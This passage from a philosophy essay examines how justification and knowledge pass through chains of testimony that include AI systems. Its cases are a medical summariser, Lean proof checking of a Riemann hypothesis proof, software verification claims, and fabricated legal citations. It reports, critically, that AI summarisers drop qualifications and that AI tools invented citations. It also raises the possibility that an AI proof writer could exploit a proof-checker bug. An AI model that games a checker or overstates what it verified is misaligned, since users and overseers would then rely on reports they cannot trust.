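This goes further than the case of Stella, the creationist teacher, who had excellent grounds for her lesson and lacked only the belief, because Persia believes what she says but lacks the justification for it. If Lackey is right, a chain can give the end user a justification that an earlier link lacked. Suppose the hospital's computer department emails the nurse to say that the summariser is mixing up trials, when the fault is really in another system. The nurse has no reason to doubt the email but ignores it, and reads the patient an accurate summary. The patient is justified in believing the summary and the nurse is not, only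 because the patient doesn't know about the email.

Defenders of the transmission view have tried to avoid this result. One reply, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that evidence serious enough to make Persia's belief improper also makes it improper for her to tell Fred and for Fred to rely on her. Christopher Green supports this with an analogy from agency law, which holds employers responsible for what employees do on their behalf. Fred uses Persia as his agent for finding out about badgers, so her misconduct counts against him. But an employer who has to pay for an employee's carelessness may still have hired the employee sensibly. The analogy therefore shows at most that something is wrong with Fred's belief, and it can still be reasonable for him to hold it.

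Stephen Wright replies with a dilemma in *In Defence of Transmission* (2015). He holds that a speaker's justification passes to a listener only if the listener presumes that the speaker has some. If Fred presumes nothing about Persia's justification, the case doesn't involve transmission and so can't be a counterexample to it. If Fred does presume that she is justified, he is mistaken, and Wright thinks this makes it possible to deny that Fred's own belief is justified. The second half of the dilemma is hard to accept if justification means reasonableness. The traveller who trusts the station board presumes that it is up to date, and is justified even if the board is out of date.

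The replies are stronger against the claim that Fred *knows*. Suppose 95 in 100 of Eyal's warnings are correct. Someone who ignores them all will be reporting what they saw with unreliable eyes on 95 of those occasions, and Fred happened to meet Persia on one of the other five. But her eyes were working perfectly when she saw the badger, so she was unlikely to be mistaken that day. Whether Fred knows seems to depend on whether we judge Persia by her eyesight or by her habit of ignoring warnings. A hospital has more reason to care about the habit, since a nurse who ignores one false alarm will probably ignore the next real one too.

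### A warning that the summary leaves out

Persia heard the warning, but in a chain with AI links, a warning can disappear before it reaches anyone who could believe it. Suppose the investigators state in the trial report that a third of the patients left before the 12 weeks were over, and that many of these may have relapsed. The extract includes this sentence, but the second AI system omits it, as summarisers often do with qualifications. The nurse and the patient read only that the drug lowered the rate of relapse.

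The patient's belief is still justified, because nothing the patient has read or heard raises a doubt and nobody expects patients to read trial reports. Whether the patient also has knowledge depends on whether the warning was about a real fault.

Many philosophers have held that a person knows something only if no true proposition would remove their justification if they came to believe it. If the patients who left did relapse in large numbers, there is such a proposition. The drug might still work, but the patient would be right by luck, and so would have justification without knowledge.

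The warning might also turn out to be misleading. In a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. If you heard this, you would no longer be justified in blaming Tom. But his mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so it seems that you know who took the book as long as you never hear her story. Similarly, the investigators might later trace the missing patients and find that they relapsed no more often than anyone else. The patient would then lose neither justification nor knowledge because the warning was omitted. An expert who had read the warning but missed the follow-up would be worse off than the patient.

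This kind of luck does not justify dropping the warning. The summariser could not tell whether the fault was real, and would presumably have dropped the warning either way.

### A warning that nobody understands

A summariser can also keep a warning that doesn't help the reader. Suppose the summary reports a lower rate of relapse "in the per-protocol analysis", and the nurse reads this out to the patient. The phrase means that the investigators counted only the patients who followed the treatment plan. This can make a drug look better than it is, because patients who stop taking it when it doesn't work aren't counted. The patient hearing this doesn't know the phrase, and may even think it means that the investigators followed the rules.

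Michael Bergmann distinguishes defeaters that take effect as soon as a person acquires them from those that take effect later. In his example, your younger brother tells you that when your sister says your cousin Maggie is downstairs, it is code for "Maggie is at her boyfriend's house". You already believe that Maggie is at her boyfriend's house, so your sister's remark gives you no reason for doubt when you hear it. Then your very reliable older brother tells you that there was never any code, and your sister's earlier remark now counts against your belief.

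"Per-protocol" works the same way. The patient remains justified until somebody explains the phrase. When the pharmacist explains it, the patient loses some of that justification, and the defeater is the phrase the nurse read out combined with the meaning the pharmacist gave. The patient's knowledge again depends on the facts. The patient may have known all along that the drug works if it did just as well when the investigators counted everyone, but otherwise never knew.

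A listener who can tell that a remark is a technical qualification can reasonably become slightly less confident, even if she doesn't understand it. Defeat can be partial, as when someone with the expression she has when joking tells you that what looks like rain on your window comes from a neighbour's hose. But a patient who mistakes the warning for reassurance has no clue that it is a qualification.

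The nurse may be less well placed than the patient who heard the same words. If the nurse's training covered the phrase, the nurse has evidence that should raise a doubt, which makes the nurse like Persia and the patient like Fred.

### A retraction that arrives too late

Suppose that a month after the nurse speaks to the patient, the journal retracts the trial report. The AI summary is still on the hospital's website, and nobody tells the nurse or the patient.

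If the journal was right to retract the report, perhaps because someone had invented the data, the patient never had knowledge, because the fault was there before the retraction revealed it. The patient's belief remains justified until they learn of the retraction.

A mistaken retraction is a harder case. Suppose a rival accuses the investigators of inventing data, the journal retracts the report, and an inquiry later clears the investigators. Does the patient still know that the drug works between the retraction and the inquiry's finding? Gilbert Harman's examples from 1973 have the same structure. In one, a reporter sees the assassination of a political leader and phones the story to a newspaper. The leader's associates, who fear a coup, then announce on national television that the bullet killed a secret service man instead. Jill reads the newspaper but misses the broadcast. Everything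 she believes about the assassination is true and well supported, but Harman thinks she does not know that the leader is dead, because there is contrary evidence all around her.

Madison thinks Jill probably does know. She was lucky to come across the newspaper and not the broadcast, but plenty of knowledge depends on luck in finding good evidence. Luck destroys knowledge when a belief could easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Jill's belief could not easily have been false if her method was reading that report, but it could have been if her method was relying on trustworthy news sources in general, because she might have turned on the television.

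The patient's case also depends on how narrowly we describe what the patient relied on. The patient could not easily have gone wrong by relying on that particular summary, but if they were relying on whatever medical news came along, they could easily have heard of the retraction and falsely concluded that the trial was worthless. The narrower description seems more natural for a patient who has asked one nurse one question, so the patient probably keeps both justification and knowledge despite the mistaken retraction.

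Harman held that contrary evidence a person has not seen can destroy knowledge without affecting justification. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that this position is not viable, and that such evidence either has no bearing on knowledge or removes it *by* defeating justification. The argument concerns evidence that a person lacks, so it doesn't affect the ordinary cases above in which the trial was faulty.

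Goldberg's second option fits people who should have seen the evidence. In another of Harman's examples, your friend Donald has gone to Italy but has arranged for you to receive letters, postmarked San Francisco, in which he claims to be in that city. You have been away, and the letters are unopened in your pile of post. A retraction notice in the nurse's inbox is much like one of these letters. If her job includes reading such notices, Goldberg's view implies that she has lost both justification and knowledge, even though she has not read the notice and the retraction was a mistake. *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) starts from the same idea, that evidence a person should have had can defeat justification.

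Evidentialists hold that only the evidence a person has can affect justification. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* argues for a better way than Goldberg's to reach the right verdicts about people who neglect what others properly expect of them. An evidentialist could say, for example, that the nurse has some reason to be less confident because she knows she has a month of unread notices. But this knowledge gives her the same reason whether or not the retraction is among them. If the unread retraction makes a further difference, as Goldberg thinks, the difference must come from her duties, not her evidence.

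### Do published error rates give everyone a reason for doubt?

A user who has no specific warning about a summary may still have read that AI systems make things up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. In the firm's October results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the lowest rates among the leading models were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In a November post, the firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

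Astra's rate of 59 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined to answer. It does not mean that 59 percent of all Astra's answers are wrong. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 59 percent, it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, which is 24 percent of all the questions.

The difference is just as large for a model that seldom guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Together with its hallucination rate of 11 percent, this implies about 586 right answers in 1,000, 46 wrong ones, and 368 questions that it declined or answered only in part. It was wrong on about 5 percent of all questions and about 7 percent of those it answered fully.

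The last of these figures is the most useful to someone who has just received an answer. The hallucination rate applies to questions that the model cannot answer correctly. A user who does not already know the answer cannot tell whether their question is one of these, but they can see that the model answered. A low hallucination rate also does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

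Even the 7 percent applies to a particular kind of question. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, its designers picked questions that are hard for the leading models, which have to answer without documents or tools. A summariser that has the trial report has an easier task, and it fails in other ways, such as leaving something out. Scores also depend on which questions are in the test. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models scored lower, although they had not got worse.

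The nurse should use the error rate for the group of cases most like her own. Statisticians call this group the *reference class*. Ideally, it would consist of summaries that the same system wrote of other trial reports, with the same instructions, and the error rate would be for the same kind of detail. The medical newsletter's tests come closer to this than any quiz, although they mostly used older models. Those models got the patient population right far more often than the number of patients, so a nurse with no other evidence would have reason to distrust the number of patients in such a summary, but much less reason to distrust the age range. A narrower class is usually a better guide, but only if somebody has tested enough cases in it.

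An error rate above zero cannot be enough to defeat a belief. Nurses, timetables and textbooks are all sometimes wrong, and if that were enough to remove justification, hardly anyone would be justified in believing what they are told. An error rate gives a reason for doubt when it shows that a source is less reliable than the user had assumed. Someone who thought a system was right 99 times in 100 should become less confident on learning that it is right 93 times, but someone who had expected 80 would be reassured. A reductionist could count the 93% figure among the positive reasons for trusting the system.

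Not everyone will know a rate just because it has been published, either. A patient who has never heard of these tests does not have the doubt and has no evidence that supports it, so Lackey would find no defeater. On Goldberg's view, much depends on who the person is. The hospital manager who chose the summariser, unlike the patient, should have known how often it leaves out an age limit.

### Learning that a link was an AI system

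Sometimes the doubt is about who wrote the words. Suppose the hospital publishes a drug bulletin under the pharmacy's name. The nurse has trusted it for a year, assuming a pharmacist writes it, and then learns that an AI system writes it and nobody edits it.

Discoveries like this can be unsettling even when the source is good. Peter Graham imagines a man raised where people use "blue" for red and "red" for blue. Scientists fit him with glasses that reverse the colours he sees, so everything he says about colours is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a listener who learned that the sky looks red to him would be very alarmed and probably stop trusting him. That would be sensible if the listener knew nothing more, but a listener who also knew about the glasses would have no reason left to doubt what he says about colours.

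The nurse, too, knows only part of what happened. She trusted the bulletin because she had reasons to trust pharmacists, and the discovery undercuts those reasons for trusting it. Until then her belief was reasonable, although it rested on a false assumption. Reductionists would now ask her for evidence about the AI system instead, and so would non-reductionists who deny that AI output is testimony.

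The discovery can also make things she learned earlier relevant. She may have read months ago that AI summaries of medical research often claim more than the research supports. That gave her no reason to doubt the bulletin while she thought a pharmacist wrote it. Like the sister's remark about Maggie, what she read becomes a defeater only when combined with something she learns later.

How much confidence she should lose depends on how the system compares with the pharmacist she had imagined. If tests showed that it leaves out fewer age limits than busy pharmacists do, she should become more confident in the bulletin. If she dislikes AI but has no evidence against this system, Lackey's view implies that her distrust still defeats her belief. Graham and Lyons would tell her to give up the distrust.

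The hospital's silence about the AI system is a separate reason for doubt. If the managers forgot to mention the system, their silence is little evidence of whether the bulletin is accurate. If they hid it because they expected staff to object, the nurse has reason to wonder what else they have hidden, and this doubt extends even to leaflets that a pharmacist wrote.

Disclosure can also take away knowledge that the nurse already had. If the system is reliable and last month's bulletin reported the trial faithfully, she may well have known what the trial found, at least on views that do not require every link in the chain to have knowledge. If she then learns only that an AI system wrote the bulletin, she may no longer be justified in believing the finding, even though the trial, the bulletin and the system have not changed. Without justification, she no longer knows it. She can regain the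 knowledge by comparing the bulletin with the trial report.

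## When can a proof check replace trust in earlier links?

The nurse could regain her knowledge only by going back to the trial report. In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check a proof directly and ignore its history, because if the proof is correct, the theorem is true no matter who wrote the proof or how many careless people passed it on. But some proofs are so long that only a computer can check them.

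### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two neighbouring regions the same colour. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that this smallest map could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

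The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, meaning read it through and see that every step follows. Mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence that a machine worked properly, which in his view made their knowledge partly experimental. But readers of long ordinary proofs also rely on memory. By page 300, a reader no longer sees that page 10 was right and only remembers having checked it.

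Tyler Burge thought that relying on memory in this way does not weaken a belief's justification, because memory preserves whatever support the belief already had. His 1998 paper *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* extended his account of testimony to computer-aided proofs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge* lists this extension among his main contributions.

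A belief has *a priori* warrant if its support does not come from sense experience, as with 5 + 7 = 12. Graham, in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, describes Burge's view that a reader can have a priori warrant for believing that someone has asserted something, and that accepting the assertion can then give the reader a priori warrant for its content. On this account, if the sender knows the content a priori, the reader can come to know it a priori too.

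Mathematics suits these claims because a theorem means the same thing whoever states it. Anyone who knows what the words mean can understand the four-colour theorem, but to understand "I left it there yesterday", a hearer also has to know who is speaking, when and about what.

Burge also held that experience can defeat an a priori belief without having supported it. News of a faulty memory chip would be a reason to doubt the four-colour theorem, but it doesn't follow that the theorem's support came from evidence about memory chips. This seems a good answer to part of Tymoczko's complaint. It is harder to say who the sender was, because the computer had no knowledge and no person had gone through all the cases, so nobody seems to have had a priori knowledge to pass on. Perhaps the people who understood why the program's method was sound can take the sender's place.

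An obvious objection is that people can learn what a printout contains only by looking at it, so experience must provide some of the support. Burge's critics include John Biro, Albert Casullo and Anna-Sara Malmgren, and by 2011 Burge himself had concluded that warrant from testimony is always empirical. He kept the Acceptance Principle, so on his revised view mathematicians can still get knowledge from a computer, but that knowledge is empirical.

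### How a proof assistant works

Appel and Haken's programs dealt with one theorem, and a sceptic had to trust or examine them. A *proof assistant* is a general program for writing and checking proofs, and mathematicians have since used one to check the four-colour theorem. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

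In a talk about Lean, de Moura (2025) gives a small example that uses the definition of an odd number. A similar example shows what the user has to supply:

- *Definition:* a whole number is odd if it equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*.
- *Statement:* the product of two odd numbers is odd.
- *Proof:* if the numbers are 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, their product is 2(2*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1.

The proof gives 2*ab* + *a* + *b* as the value of *k*. Lean then only has to confirm that the two expressions for the product are equal, which follows from algebra. If the proof had used *ab* + *a* + *b* instead, Lean would have rejected it. When *a* and *b* are both 1, for example, the product is 9, but the mistaken value of *k* gives 7.

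A small program called the *kernel* decides whether to accept a proof. Users don't have to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject any proof with a mistake. The length of the proof doesn't matter, provided the computer has enough time and memory. Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

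Acceptance by the kernel is much more informative than rejection. The kernel can reject a proof of a true theorem because of a single misprint. But a false theorem has no correct proof, so the kernel can accept a proof of one only if something is wrong with the check.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Instead of a paper, Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million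 lines of Lean.

A reader who heard only the announcement had good reason to doubt it, because such announcements have a terrible record and language models are known for making things up. Suppose one in 1,000 such announcements is correct. A "yes, it's correct" passed through five links, each right 95 percent of the time, would raise the probability only from 0.1 to about 0.4 percent. Now suppose a kernel accepts every correct proof and one in a million faulty ones. Its acceptance would raise the probability to 99.9 percent, and the reader would no longer need to know anything about Alpöge, Claude or the record of earlier announcements.

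The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain and use the software, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were both correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo. Lean compiled all 175,187 files without errors, and its kernel accepted them all. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

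Rubinstein ran this check with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same AI that had helped find the proof. Claude only helped to run the kernels, which determined whether the proof was correct, whereas the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its own citations were real relied on its answer. Rubinstein also published the scripts, and other people who ran their own checks got the same result.

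On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, that proves exactly the same statements. Six kernels accepted it when Rubinstein tested it. At 1,000 lines a day, the original proof would take 47 years to read and the shorter one 11 weeks.

Tymoczko's complaint applies to the original proof even more than it did to Appel and Haken's. Rubinstein was also writing a guide in ordinary mathematical style, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on the Lean code for thirteen steps it didn't prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore know that the hypothesis was true before most of them had any idea why. They still wanted an explanation, but their confidence in the theorem didn't depend on having one.

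The case also shows how a chain can start with a source that has no knowledge. If Claude knows nothing, the first-link principle implies that nobody can know the hypothesis just by taking Claude's word for it. But someone who runs the kernel and understands the result isn't taking Claude's word, and can be the first link in a new chain.

### What a mathematician who cites the proof still relies on

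A mathematician who now cites the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem can ignore how Claude found the proof but still relies on the formal statement, the definitions and axioms, the checking program, the hardware, and the people who reported the check.

The formal statement has to match the conjecture. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example of how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a version that only requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be natural numbers is false, because they could all be 0. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the real conjecture is more dangerous.

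Sometimes the formal proof is of a different theorem from the paper's main one. When OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for instance, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees a paper with Lean code may assume that a computer has checked the result in the title.

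The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to trust. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Experts had vetted the statement, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The definitions also need checking, because a formal statement about the zeta function means what mathematicians intend only if Lean defines that function correctly. Mathlib includes proofs that its zeta function has properties mathematicians expect, such as a value of −1/2 at zero, that a wrong definition would be unlikely to produce. Checking definitions can be much harder in other fields. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long and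 whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups in that statement.

Axioms are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Someone could make any theorem easy to prove by adding it as an axiom, so checkers list the axioms that a proof depends on. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard ones, and doubting those would mean doubting much more than this proof. As Hales explains, Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that mathematicians can translate between a logic very like Lean's and ordinary set theory plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets.

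The kernel might also contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports that several bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs, because a system that can make millions of attempts may stumble on a bug that no human would have. My one-in-a-million figure would then be far too optimistic.

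Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to, but the worry led programmers to write many more independent checkers.

Several checkers give better protection than one if they don't share the same mistakes. The checkers that accepted the Riemann proof were written by different people in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to contain the same bug. But they all apply Lean's logic, and a flaw in that logic would affect them all. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. That proof needs a checker too, so some trust is still needed, though very little.

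A random hardware fault might make one computer accept a bad proof, but this is the smallest concern because dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code on their own machines and got the same file.

A proof check replaces trust in the links before it, but most mathematicians will never run the check and must still trust the links after it. When the Xena post's author tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Someone who reads that the Riemann proof passed is relying on testimony, like Hardwig's E, who accepts a result from D. The later links have much less to get right than the earlier ones, since they only report that a particular program accepted a particular file, and anyone with a large enough computer can check that report.

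### Proofs about software

Users can believe something that nobody proved even when a proof is correct and everyone reports it honestly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). A user might hear that these libraries are "formally verified" and conclude that they have no bugs.

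The proofs began from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. There are more possible inputs of 100 bytes than atoms in the observable universe, so a test can try only a tiny share of the possibilities, while a proof can cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

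This is a strong result, but narrower than "no bugs". An image library that turned every photograph black would pass, because it would never crash. The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. They assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V processors. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more common in practice. A library compiled for x86 is a different program at the level these proofs describe. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could prove anything, so the proof does not apply to anyone still using the old version.

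Earlier projects suggest that such limits matter. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a decade of work on cryptographic software in which large verified components stayed free of bugs, while bugs kept appearing in the unverified code around them. A user of the whole library therefore needed more assurance than the proofs provided. Nadim Kobeissi calls it "verification theatre" when a project has proofs for some components but describes them in language that implies wider coverage. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* explains that this can happen without intent to deceive.

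Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests that people name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". That would help, for the same reason that "adults under 65, over 12 weeks" helps in the drug case. But summaries tend to leave out this kind of detail. "No crash on inputs under 64 MB in a model of RISC-V" can become "secure" as easily as "lowers the rate of relapse" becomes "prevents relapse", and the kernel doesn't check what people write about the proof afterwards.

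### Why the drug claim has no such check

A proof check is possible because the proof contains everything that supports the theorem, apart from the axioms and earlier results it uses. The support for the drug claim is what happened to the patients, which a trial report can only describe. A proof assistant could confirm that the investigators' table of results implies a lower rate of relapse, which would remove the need to trust whoever did the calculation. But it would also confirm this if someone had invented the table.

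Mathematicians also agree about which steps are valid, so a program can apply the rules without judgement. Medicine has no such rules for deciding whether a result in adults under 65 applies to a patient of 70, or whether 12 weeks of benefit justifies a year of treatment. Even the claim that the drug "works" has no exact meaning until somebody decides what counts as a relapse and how large a benefit is worth having. Keles makes a similar point about software, comparing a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat, since no formula defines what makes a seat correct.

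Repeating a proof check takes only a computer and some time, whereas repeating the trial would take new patients and at least 12 weeks. Even then, a different result would not show that the first was wrong, because the patients would differ and chance affects both results. Historical claims are even harder to check because nobody can repeat the event. A computer can confirm that two copies of a Roman text match letter for letter, but it can't confirm that the author told the truth about Caesar.

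Readers can check some parts of an empirical claim mathematically. If the nurse reads in the summary that relapses fell from 40 to 30 percent, a reduction of a quarter, she can confirm the calculation without trusting anyone, but she has to trust someone for the two percentages.

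## What must each link check before passing a claim on?

A nurse who relies on someone else for the two percentages is hoping that somebody earlier in the chain checked them against the trial report. In a California insurance case, lawyers at two firms could have made a similar check, but none did.

In his sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge acting for the court, describes how a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief. The lawyer sent the outline to a second firm, K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know the outline came from AI and did not ask. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

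Wilner found the brief persuasive enough to look up the cases, and he wrote to the lawyers about two that he could not find. Later that day K&L Gates resubmitted the brief without those two cases but with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. The missing cases were an undercutting defeater, a reason to distrust everything that came from the same outline, but the lawyers treated them as two separate slips. Wilner struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He had come close to including the invented material in an order, where other lawyers could have found it and cited it.

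Either firm could have looked up 27 citations. In longer chains, where the links differ in what they can see and understand, it is less obvious who should check what.

### Three rules for dividing the work

The most demanding rule is that every link should *recheck everything*, going back to the origin before passing a claim on. In the drug chain, the nurse would read the trial report before speaking to the patient, and would probably notice the age limit and the 12 weeks. Nobody would depend on anyone else's diligence. But if comparing the summary with the report takes 20 minutes and 200 nurses use the same summary, they will spend about 67 hours on a check one person could have done once. Hardwig's physicists could not have followed this rule. And a nurse who reads the report without understanding "per-protocol" may repeat the claim more confidently without having better grounds for it.

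Each link has much less work to do if it only *checks its own step*, comparing what it passes on with what it received. The people who run the research agent compare its extract with the trial report and find that the extract omits the 12 weeks. The people who run the summariser compare the summary with the extract and find that the summary changes "lowered" to "prevents". The nurse only has to repeat the summary accurately. If everyone does this well, the claim reaches the patient intact and nobody repeats anyone else's work.

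However, once an error gets past the step where it arose, nobody will look for it again, because every later link compares its words with a text that already contains the error. A nurse who repeats "prevents relapse" word for word has followed the rule. Small changes can also add up. "Over 12 weeks" might become "over about three months", then "over several months", then "in the longer term". A reasonable checker could accept each rewording, but the last one is far from what the trial found.

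In the drug chain, the best rule is for each link to *check whatever later links cannot*. This gives each check to the last person who has both the evidence and the competence to make it. The nurse may have no subscription to the journal and only a few minutes for each patient, and the patient has neither the report nor the training to read it. The age limit, the duration and the choice of verb therefore have to be right before the summary reaches the ward. The nurse, in turn, has to compare the patient's age, 70, with the trial's limit, because nobody earlier in the chain knew the patient's age and the patient doesn't know there is a limit.

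This rule doesn't settle who should act when several links could make the same check. A lawyer at Ellis George might have assumed that K&L Gates would look up the cases while finishing the brief, and a lawyer at K&L Gates might have assumed that Ellis George had already done so. One named lawyer has to take responsibility for the check and tell the others when it is done.

A link also has to guess who will rely on the claim next. A hospital that posts a summary on its website does not know whether a pharmacist or a frightened patient will read it. It is safest to assume that readers can check only what the summary equips them to check. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* similarly calls for AI systems to let users see which evidence supports which claim and why the system selected it, and challenge the claim if the evidence falls short. A list of citations at the end doesn't achieve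 this, because the reader still has to work out which one, if any, supports the sentence about relapse.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose 10 wrong claims reach a checker that catches 80 percent of them, so 2 get through. If a second checker is equally careful and makes independent mistakes, an average of 0.4 wrong claims remain. If the second checker instead assumes that someone has already done the work, and catches only 20 percent of the wrong claims that reach it, 1.6 remain.

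The table assumes that a checker who relaxes this way rejects 1 percent of true claims. It also includes a pair of checkers who both relax because each relies on the other.

| Who checks | Wrong claims passed on | True claims passed on | Share of passed claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One careful checker | 2 | 85.5 | 2.3% |
| Two careful checkers | 0.4 | 81.2 | 0.5% |
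| One careful, then one relaxed | 1.6 | 84.6 | 1.9% |
| Two relaxed checkers | 6.4 | 88.2 | 6.8% |

Two relaxed checkers let through more than three times as many wrong claims as one careful checker. If adding a relaxed second checker makes the first catch 75 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, the two together miss as many as the first did alone.

Repeated careful checking also makes each round of objections less reliable. The first checker rejects 12.5 claims, of which 8 are wrong. The second careful checker rejects about 5.9, of which only 1.6 are wrong, so nearly three-quarters of the second checker's objections are mistaken. Only one in 14 of a third careful checker's objections would be right. Anyone who had to deal with these objections would soon learn to ignore them, including the correct ones.

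These figures count against making every link recheck everything, but they assume that all the checkers look for the same errors. A pharmacist who compares the summary's age limit with the trial report and a nurse who compares it with the patient's age can catch different errors. But two checkers who both read only the abstract will share errors, as language models do, and the second may find neither of the 2 wrong claims that the first missed.

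### How well professionals catch wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bears on whether 80 percent is a realistic figure for a professional reviewing an AI system's output. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each one on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They also saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

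When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and the most experienced 46 percent. The least experienced therefore did about as well as the relaxed checker in the table, although they had the image in front of them and knew that grading it was their job.

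Showing people an AI system's reasons may not help them much in catching its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered this by 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9 points, even though the highlighted areas could have nothing to do with the disease.

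Both experiments tested judgement about images and symptoms, which is harder than comparing two sentences, so a pharmacist with the trial report open should catch "prevents" far more often than a junior radiologist catches a wrong grade. But the experiments suggest that seeing an answer first makes it harder to see anything else. The pharmacist could write down the age range, the duration and the main result from the report before opening the summary, then check the summary against those notes, although this takes longer than only reading the summary.

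### When a human override does harm

Experiments on wrong advice have to include a lot of it. But if an AI system is usually right, reviewers can do more harm by rejecting its good answers than they prevent by catching its bad ones. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* cites research on the opposite of over-reliance, "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an automated source that outperforms them because they have seen it make a minor mistake.

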